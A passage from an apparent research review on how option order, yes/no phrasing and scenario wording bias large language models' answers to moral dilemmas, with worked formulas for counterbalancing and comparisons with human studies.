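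All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but order also affects newer ones. In the transitivity study by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of five models, but it kept the same pattern in only three of six blocks when the order within each pair was reversed. Physical harm ranked as the least bad of the seven wrongs in four of the reversed rankings and in none of the original ones.

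Those models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning can reduce the effect of answer position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to factual multiple-choice questions in each of four positions and compared each model's best and worst scores. When models answered in English without examples or reasoning, the difference was 15.3 percentage points for a small Qwen3 model, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's difference to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Models in an extended reasoning mode showed almost no position effect. These questions have correct answers that reasoning can find, so the improvement may not carry over to dilemmas.

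Option order can affect a model's answers to individual items even when its totals look balanced. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two persuaders shown in random order, and 12 of them chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. A model in that range could still favor the first option on some items and the second on others. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that, in a test of social bias, using one fixed order of the options changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved.

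### What counterbalancing does to the estimate

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, presenting each item equally often in every order or label assignment. A model that always answers "Case 1" then gets a choice share of 50% and an AMCE of 0, so its habit no longer looks like a value. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether labels or positions matter more, and that changing the order of the options is the only remedy that works for hosted models that return only text.

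Counterbalancing doesn't recover the size of a real preference, however. Suppose a model takes the first slot on half its trials, whatever is there, and on the other half chooses to divert the trolley 90% of the time. It diverts in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of trials when "divert" comes first, and in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% when it comes second. The average is 70%. In general, if the model takes a fixed slot in a share α of trials and its preference is p, then

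measured share = α/2 + (1 − α)p.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for models that sometimes choose at random. In both cases, answers that ignore content pull the measured share towards 50%. If 70% of people would divert, the measured share for the model in the example matches theirs exactly, and counterbalancing has hidden a difference of 20 points.

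The difference between the two orders can help to recover the preference, but only with an assumption about how the pull works. If the model simply takes the first slot on some trials, then α = 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and the preference is 0.45/0.5 = 90%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume instead that position adds a constant push to the log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of choosing x = preference for x ± push.

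The sign depends on whether x comes first or second. In the example, the two log-odds, 2.94 and −0.20, average 1.37, which corresponds to a preference of 80%. The same answers give 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the method. A dilemma with an overwhelming reason on one side can help decide between the two assumptions. If the model takes the first slot on half its trials regardless of content, it chooses the better option at most half the time when that option comes second. A constant push hardly matters when the preference is strong enough.

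For this reason, researchers should report the order-consistency rate, the share of items on which a respondent chooses the same course of action in both orders. They also need to know how often answers agree when nothing changes. The model in the example looks the same on average as one with a plain 70% preference, but the two agreement rates separate them:

| Model | "Divert" first | "Divert" second | Average | Repeats agree, same order | Answers agree, opposite orders |
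|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes first slot half the time | 95% | 45% | 70% | 70.5% | 45.5% |
| No position effect | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% | 58% |

Published rates of consistency across answer orders vary widely. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether to tell a woman that her husband, your brother, is cheating on her. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both orders 96.1% of the time, and GPT-3.5 94.8%. These rates are far higher than those of Oh and Demberg's open models, so a model's consistency on one set of dilemmas is weak evidence of its consistency on another.

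Yuan and colleagues measured values only on dilemmas that a model answered the same way in both orders and in two other forms of the question. This removes unstable answers, but it can exaggerate a preference. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 dilemmas consistently and chooses truth over loyalty in 54 of those 60, or 90%. If the other 40 count as evenly split, the figure for all 100 is 74%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a rule that keeps every item, accepting a preference if both orders agree and otherwise assigning one at random. In this example, that rule would also give 74% on average.

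Models can be inconsistent even when the answer order is fixed. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models which of two Moral Machine characters should be sacrificed, using both orders, four wordings and random labels. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. All seven models' choices departed from a single ranking by more than random noise would explain, even within one order and one wording.

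### Defect or indifference

An answer that follows the option order can mean that the model failed to weigh the outcomes. Oh and Demberg take this view, writing that models favor a label when they can't make a moral judgment. The same pattern can also mean that the model weighed the outcomes and found them equal. When forced to choose, a model with no preference may always answer "A".

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that when a model's choice changes with the order of the options, the model is indifferent between them. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, usually running each prompt ten times, and averaged the results over both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. On pairs where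 the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". For many models, averaging over both orders also made it easier to predict choices on new pairs from a single scale of how much the model values each outcome.

This is good evidence that a model can have preferences and a position or label effect at the same time, but weaker evidence that the effect expresses indifference. A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same answers about the car, because it would decide close choices but not override strong preferences. Averaging would also improve the predictions under either explanation, since it cancels the effect.

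Slightly improving one option would be a better test of indifference. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers $5,000 to $3,000, it should take $5,000 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, it wasn't indifferent between $3,000 and the car. The same test works for a dilemma between one man and one woman. If the model's choice follows the order, researchers can add a second woman and see whether the choice now follows the content. A model that keeps choosing by position could be ignoring the content, or it could have values that don't trade off at any fixed rate, so this result rules out simple indifference but doesn't prove a defect.

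Researchers can also ask the model to rate each course of action separately, as Huang did, so that there is no answer order. If the model is indifferent on the dilemmas where order decides its choice, it should give the courses nearly equal ratings. If it rates one much higher, it has a preference that the forced choice did not measure.

Offering a "no preference" answer seems more direct, but models use such options unevenly. GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could answer "A", "B" or "TIE" when comparing responses, and it declared a tie in only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs. Most of its A-or-B choices were probably not arbitrary. Among 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally when rating each response separately, its direct comparisons agreed with the reference preference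 78.5% of the time. Equal ratings can therefore also hide a preference if the scale is too coarse. A tie option is most useful when researchers check whether the model picks it on the same items where its forced choices depend on answer order.

The right explanation may differ between models. Some of the small models Oh and Demberg tested followed the option labels even when one option killed nobody, which is hard to explain as indifference. Indifference is quite plausible for a larger model choosing between a man and a woman.

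The meaning of a model-human gap also depends on why the model favors one position. Suppose people spare the woman in 55% of dilemmas, while a model always takes the first option and so spares her in 50% after counterbalancing. If the model does this because it is indifferent between the outcomes, 50% describes its stance, and the five-point gap is a small difference in values. If it never weighed the outcomes, the 50% contains no information about its values.

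## Yes/no phrasing and the direction of the question

Many studies of moral dilemmas describe one course of action, ask whether to take it, and allow only the answers "yes" and "no". The researchers choose the course of action, and so whether "yes" means acting or holding back. If a model gives one answer too readily, that choice determines which moral view the model seems to hold.

### A preference for inaction and a pull towards "no"

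Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people in three studies and looked for the source of the differences in a fourth. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (as listed by Dolan, 2025, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

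The models either advised someone or answered as a person in the situation would. These are different tasks, because a model told to imitate people may be predicting their answers rather than giving its own.

In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action, even when acting would do more good. In the other nine dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people.

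The second study was preregistered, with its plan fixed in advance. It had 474 participants (the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave 490) and used reworded versions of the same dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" (the preprint named GPT-4o as an exception), so their advice could reverse when the question asked about the opposite course. People showed no bias toward "no".

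A third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and again found both biases in models. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

Omission bias can be a moral view. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who holds this view will often refuse to act when a cost-benefit calculation favors acting. A yes-no bias can't be a moral view, because reversing the question changes neither what anyone would do nor who would be harmed. But a single question can't tell the two apart. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate needs help:

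| Question | Respondent who always prefers inaction | Respondent who always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting to help? | stays | stays |
| Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | stays | leaves |

With only the first question, a habit of saying "no" looks exactly like omission bias.

A similar comparison can separate omission bias from altruism. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. An omission bias alone would have lowered the first figure and raised the second by a similar amount. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the models chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time overall, so they seem to have been both more altruistic than people and more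 inclined to do nothing.

Omission bias can also appear without a yes/no question. Huang took 19 dilemmas word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Five of the stories in the main analysis come in two versions, one where the greater-good course is an action and one where it is an omission. In a story about an endowment, models rated the greater-good course 0.58 higher on the −1 to 1 scale when it was an omission than when it was an action, averaged over all 23 configurations. The difference was 0.21 in a story about assisted suicide and between −0.01 and 0.06 in the other three. The two versions of a story also differ in other details, so this isn't a pure test, but it suggests that newer models' preference for inaction depends on the case more than a general rule would.

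### The evidence on fine-tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only the initial training on text, one was trained further (fine-tuned) as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, the cause seems to be something in chatbot training rather than fine-tuning in general.

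This evidence comes from one family of models. A model without chatbot training may also follow questions so poorly that it answers almost at random, which would make any bias look small. Even if chatbot training causes the omission bias, the bias could still be a value, because training is how a model would acquire values.

### The flip-pair formulas

Asking the question in both directions produces a flip pair. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favor the greater-good course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the share that favor the same course when "no" stands for it. Huang's formulas are

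z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The first, z, estimates the stance. It is 1 if the respondent always favors the greater-good course, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it is evenly divided. The second, b, is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers across the two forms, so a negative b indicates a tendency to answer "no". A respondent who always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, which gives z = 0 and b = −1.

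Suppose a model has p₊ = 0.30 and p₋ = 0.80. Then

- z = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10
- b = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50

A researcher who used only the first form would report that the model chooses the greater-good course 30% of the time, and one who used only the second would report 80%. The balanced choice share is (1 + z)/2 = 55%. If 55% of people choose the greater-good course in both forms, a study with one form would find a 25-point gap whose direction depends on the form used, and a study with both would find no gap.

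### Braun's test with legal texts

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with statements in surveys. Braun gave five models classification tasks based on legal documents and worded each question in several ways. In the neutral wording, for example, the model had to choose whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". In the other wordings, it had to answer yes or no to whether the clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

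In English, models gave between 31% and 203% more answers against the statement in the plain yes/no form than in the neutral form. In the "disagree" form, four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they had chosen "Void" and its equivalents in the neutral form. Braun concluded that models are biased towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The published counts don't support this conclusion. A "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the right comparison is with the neutral answer "Valid", not "Void". The table recalculates the English results as the share of answers that affirm the statement:

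| Model | Neutral form | "Do you agree?" (answers "yes") | "Do you disagree?" (answers "no") | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

Four models answered "yes" more often than "no" across the two yes/no forms, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. All five rejected the statement more often in both forms than in the neutral one. They may be inclined to reject statements that someone asks them to endorse. The neutral form also always listed the affirming answer first, which may have led the models to choose it more often.

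Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and Braun's questions had correct answers, unlike moral dilemmas. The study is good evidence that yes/no phrasing changes models' answers, but it doesn't independently confirm the bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

### Word, position and verdict

Even a correctly computed b doesn't show what causes the pull. In a question that ends "Answer yes or no", the answer "no" is a particular word, the last option printed, and a negative verdict. Any of these could be the cause. A flip pair can't separate them, because "no" is still all three when the question is reversed.

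Huang therefore varied them separately. The first step combined the direction of the question with the order of the answers. A typical pair asks "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action and is otherwise identical, and each question appears with "yes" first and with "no" first. If b₁ is the bias with "yes" first and b₂ the bias with "no" first, then

word part = (b₁ + b₂)/2 and position part = (b₁ − b₂)/2.

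The two parts add up to b₁, the bias in the usual "yes or no" order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had b₁ = −0.91, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time. The word part was −0.70 and the position part −0.21. With "no" printed first, the bias b₂ was therefore about −0.48, and the model still answered "no" about 74% of the time.

The word part still mixes the word "no" with the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. One form asks whether the model approves and tells it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. The eight forms cover every combination of approve or oppose, which letter means yes, and which answer is printed first.

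Verdict attachment is the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones over all eight forms. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because "A" means yes in half the forms. A model that always picks the last option also scores zero. So does a model that firmly approves, because it answers yes to "approve" and no to "oppose". The score differs from zero only if a model favors the same verdict, yes or no, under both wordings.

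These are the results without reasoning, averaged over the dilemmas:

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word part | Position part | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
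| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

In the first four models, the tendency to answer "no" comes almost entirely from the printed word and its position rather than from the negative verdict. But Sonnet 4.5's exact values are uncertain. Huang could use only 43% of its complete sets of four yes/no answers, because many replies had no readable verdict, and only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had complete data with letters.

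Models can be biased when the answers are letters, too. Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.40 towards one of the two letters, whatever the letter stood for. This label effect cancels out of the verdict score.

GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite pattern. Its yes/no bias is close to zero, so a test that only reverses the question would have found little wrong. When it answered with letters, it gave affirmative verdicts about 57% of the time when the question asked about approving and about 85% of the time when it asked about opposing. Its verdict attachment was similar with numbers (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). An earlier version of Huang's paper, which tested fewer models, reported almost no verdict attachment in any frontier model, but in the later version some of the newest models had the most.

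It is less clear why Luna's attachment doesn't appear with ordinary yes/no answers. A pull towards the word "no" might cancel a pull towards the affirmative verdict, but if the two add up, the pull towards "no" would have to be about 0.45. When Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels and swapped their meanings, Luna's pull towards either word was only 0.02. English words may work differently, or the attachment may arise only when a model has to translate its verdict into a label.

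### Approving, opposing and staying neutral

The approve/oppose questions have another possible weakness. Someone may neither approve of nor oppose something, so answering "no" to both questions may be an honest expression of neutrality. Huang gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the Claude results. When the models answered in their own words, they nearly always chose a course of action. If Sonnet 4.5 were neutral, it should also have given the letter for "no" to both questions, but its tendency towards the negative verdict disappeared when it answered with letters.

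For three models, Huang also replaced "approve" and "oppose" with pairs of questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, where each question is about one of two complementary courses of action. Answering "no" to both is harder to defend as neutrality here, because the respondent has to do one or the other. The bias grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5, whereas it should have shrunk if neutrality were the main cause.

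Luna changed in a different way. Its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers, and zero was now within the margin of error for both. The word part of its yes/no bias went from −0.03 to −0.29. Luna therefore looks attached to the affirmative verdict under one way of reversing the question, but moderately biased towards "no" under another that is equally reasonable.

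These shifts were much larger than the changes in average stance when Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to questions about approving and opposing, and may not reflect a general tendency to say yes. Huang ran this check on only three models, so others could change just as much.

### What added reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. Opus 5's bias shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at its maximum setting.

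The parts of the bias didn't always shrink together. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position part from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word part about the same. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning data about two weeks after the rest, so changes in the service in between may have contributed.

The two smaller GPT models show why the yes/no bias alone is a poor measure of improvement:

| Model and measure | No reasoning | Low setting | High setting |
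|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, yes/no bias | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, verdict attachment | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, yes/no bias | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, verdict attachment | +0.42 | +0.32 | +0.22 |

Luna's yes/no bias hardly changed, while its verdict attachment fell by almost half. GPT-5.4 mini's yes/no bias increased at the low setting and then fell partway back.

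The reasoning settings also don't reliably show how much a model reasoned. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Luna produced none on 60.5%. When Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used only seven. Researchers should therefore check whether a model reasoned before they report that reasoning made no difference.

Reasoning can also change the stance itself. Luna's stance in the eight letter forms, where 0 is a tie, rose from −0.28 without reasoning to +0.08 at the high setting. Its ratings of a dilemma about medicine moved the same way, from about −0.02 to +0.51 in one version of the story. Even after balancing every question, researchers could find that Luna favours the greater good less than people do at one setting and more at another. Both are stances of the same model, so the researchers have to decide which setting to compare with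 people.

### What a balanced yes/no test can miss

Asking in both directions cancels a constant pull towards "yes" or "no" in z, whether the pull comes from the word, the position or the verdict. As with answer order, balancing doesn't restore the size of the stance. Because p₊ and p₋ must lie between 0 and 1,

|z| + |b| ≤ 1.

When b is −0.91, z must lie between −0.09 and +0.09, which means choice shares between about 45% and 55%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore looks nearly undecided on average in the usual "yes or no" order, although its ratings of individual dilemmas range from −0.95 to +0.67. If 80% of people favored an action and a model with this bias favored it just as strongly, a balanced yes/no test would still show a gap of at least 25 points.

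The cancellation also requires the pull to be equally strong in both forms of the question. Suppose a model is evenly divided, but its pull towards "no" is stronger when the question contains "oppose", perhaps because "no, I don't oppose it" is a double negative. If the pull adds 10 points to "no" in the approve form and 30 points in the oppose form, then p₊ = 0.40 and p₋ = 0.80. The formulas give b = −0.40 and z = 0.20, so the model seems to favor the course 60% of the time even though it has no leaning.

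A value of b near zero doesn't prove that the measurement is unbiased either. Opposing biases can cancel out, or the test may consist mostly of dilemmas where the model's preference is strong, which leaves little room for bias to show.

Measuring a model's bias once and subtracting it from later results might correct an average over many dilemmas, but not the result for a particular one. Huang tried something close to this with Haiku 4.5, using its results on the original dilemmas to predict its biases on ten new ones. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones, at −0.44 against −0.49 for the word part and −0.37 against −0.32 for the position part. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39.

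Such a correction can also go out of date. Between June and August 2026, a measure of answer-order effects in Sonnet 4.6 shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name and documented version had not changed. Its measured pull towards "no" stayed at −0.27 over the same period.

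## Wording of the scenario and of the moral question

Even when researchers balance the answer order and the direction of the question, their results can still depend on the wording. Wording affects people's answers too, so a change in a model's answer after rewording shows a difference from people only if the same rewording affects people less or in another direction.

### Three kinds of rewording

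Rewordings of a dilemma differ in what they leave unchanged:

- Surface edits change details that have no bearing on the choice, such as the weather.
- Changes of emphasis or viewpoint keep the facts but alter which facts stand out or who tells the story.
- Changes to the moral question ask something else about the same events, such as what people would do instead of what is permissible.

If respondents change their answer after a surface edit, that is evidence against their holding a stance, but they may be consistent in answering differently when the moral question itself changes.

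It is not always obvious whether a change to the scenario alters the facts or only the wording. A useful test is whether a careful reader of either version could work out everything in the other. Suppose one version says that pulling the lever "will kill one person", another says that it "will save five", and both explain what happens to all six people. These versions differ only in emphasis. If the second version never mentions the person on the side track, the facts have changed.

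This holds even for people who think killing is worse than letting die, because pulling the lever kills someone in both versions.

For a change to the question, the test is whether a sensible person could answer the two questions differently. These four often appear in studies as if they were interchangeable:

| Question | Subject of the question | Why the answer may differ from the first |
|---|---|---|
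| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | What morality allows | |
| "Should I pull the lever?" | What someone ought to do | An act can be permissible without being the one to choose |
| "Would you pull the lever?" | The respondent's own conduct | People don't always do what they think is right |
| "Do people pull the lever?" | Other people's conduct | This is a factual prediction |

Anyone who thinks you should pull the lever must also think that pulling it is permissible. A consistent group of respondents can therefore say "yes" to "permissible" more often than to "should", but not less often. By contrast, the two questions in each approve/oppose pair used to measure yes-no bias are meant to pose the same decision.

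### How wording and scenario order affect people

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their choices.

In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series. This differs from the effect of answer order within a question, because the respondent's earlier judgments influence later ones.

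Moral training doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and other groups. People were more likely to judge two trolley cases alike when the case of pushing a man off a footbridge came before the case of flipping a switch. The order changed judgments of the switch case more than those of the footbridge case.

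The same researchers tried to make the effects disappear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two trolley cases in random order, then chose between a safe program and a gamble in two emergencies. In one emergency, a disease was expected to kill 800 people:

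- In the "save" version, Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody.
- The "die" version described the same programs by the number of deaths, so 600 people would die under Program A.

Both programs save 200 people on average, since 1/4 × 800 = 200. In earlier research, people tended to choose the safe program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. (The sentence "200 people would be saved" doesn't strictly say that the other 600 die, so even this classic pair is not a perfect case of changed emphasis.)

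Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. Wording and order still substantially affected philosophers' answers, no less than those of the other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who had the extra time, already knew these problems, or said they had held a stable opinion before the study.

Other rewordings affect people much less. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people whether the acts in 15 short stories were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People accepted the first two words more readily than the last two, but the differences were small. The size of an effect can also depend on the dilemma. In *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, 591 students read one of the two dilemmas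 in a positive, neutral or negative wording, with either 5 or 15 workers to save. Wording mattered overall, but its effect varied with the combination of dilemma and number of workers. Researchers therefore can't measure a rewording's effect on people in one dilemma and subtract the same amount in all the others.

Scenario order complicates comparisons between models and people because models usually answer each dilemma in a new conversation, while people often answer several in a row. If people judged the footbridge case just before the switch case, a gap between their answers and the model's on the switch case may come from that order. Researchers can avoid this by using only each person's first answer, or by giving the model the same random sequences that people saw, each in a single conversation.

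### Rewriting everyday dilemmas for models

The largest test of rewording on models, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask who was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models judged the originals and the rewrites, producing about 129,000 judgments of the rewrites. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed.

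The rewritten versions fell into three families. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post:

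| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Not unanimous in three runs of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' ordinary inconsistency. This is doubtful for GPT-4.1, whose 7.3% is nearly twice its figure in the last column. That column also overstates the models' inconsistency, because three runs offer more chances to disagree than one. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 3% of runs would fail to be unanimous on about 9% of posts (1 − 0.97³ = 0.087), but a single new run would differ only 3% of the time. So surface edits probably had a small effect of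 their own.

Some of that effect may be reasonable. One surface edit that changed the verdicts of at least three models removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about a quarrel over body image, where those details could matter.

The point-of-view result is much larger, but narrative viewpoint may not be the main reason for it. The original posts are already in the first person. Rewriting them in the first person without the forum's jargon changed 21.3% of verdicts, while rewriting them in the third person changed 27.3%, so most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator. The first-person version also replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", which isn't quite the same question, because someone can be at fault for an accident without having behaved badly.

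Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may subtly change how much control or intention a character seems to have. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but that check is too coarse to rule out such changes.

The persuasion edits can be even harder to classify. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. The edit didn't change the events, but the new sentence is some evidence about his attitude. An admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds a fact about past conduct, so a changed verdict may be a response to new evidence.

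These percentages also don't measure changes in the share of each verdict. If 12% of verdicts switch from blaming the narrator to blaming the other party and another 12% switch the opposite way, 24% of verdicts have changed but the totals are the same. The changes from surface edits roughly balanced out. The point-of-view edits moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one.

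The main text reports no test in which people judged the rewritten posts, so the results show that the models' verdicts depend on presentation, but not that they depend on it more than people's verdicts do.

### Irrelevant additions and changed circumstances

Text unrelated to a dilemma can also change a model's answer. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. They placed the stories before items from three existing sets of moral questions, and tested the images on one of those sets.

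The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Unpleasant stories made it over 30 percentage points less likely to follow a moral rule when the right choice was clear. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered its score, and across the four models tested, unpleasant stories lowered rule-following by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral stories did. Many of the effects were not statistically significant for GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four.

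Shaw and colleagues compare their results with older experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Those experiments measured how people behaved towards others in person, while the models answered written questions, so the direction of the effects can be compared but not their size.

A closer comparison comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, who rewrote dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Three rewritten versions each gave the respondent a further push towards killing him:

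- The consequentialist version adds that his death could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional version adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help.
- The relational version replaces the hostages with the respondent's family.

Only the emotional version comes close to changing emphasis alone. The consequentialist version adds the gang's possible future crimes, which a reader of the original might not have considered. The relational version changes who is in danger, and many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers, so changing one's answer there can express a value.

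Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, with 60 answers per version of each dilemma, spread over three question formats and both answer orders. They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma. People became more willing to break the rule in all three rewritten versions:

| Version | Average shift in people |
|---|---|
| Relational | 12.2 points |
| Emotional | 10.5 points |
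| Consequentialist | 8.3 points |

Most of the models' average shifts were between 5 and 15 points, so the models were not unusually sensitive to wording overall. They differed from people more in which wording changed their answers most. For most models it was the consequentialist version, which had the smallest effect on people.

A model can also match people on the original dilemmas without responding to changes as they do. Sauter and Schirmer classed answers as rule-breaking, rule-following or ambiguous, and counted how often a model's answer fell into the same class as people's. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people on 45% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in the emotional version had a correlation of −0.12 with theirs. OpenHermes, a small model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with people's.

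These correlations are uncertain because the human sample was small. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 saw each one. For a choice share near 50%, the standard error of a shift on one dilemma would be about 12 points, as large as the average shift. The correlations depend on the ranking of individual dilemmas, which is much less reliable than the average over 20 dilemmas.

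### Changing the moral question

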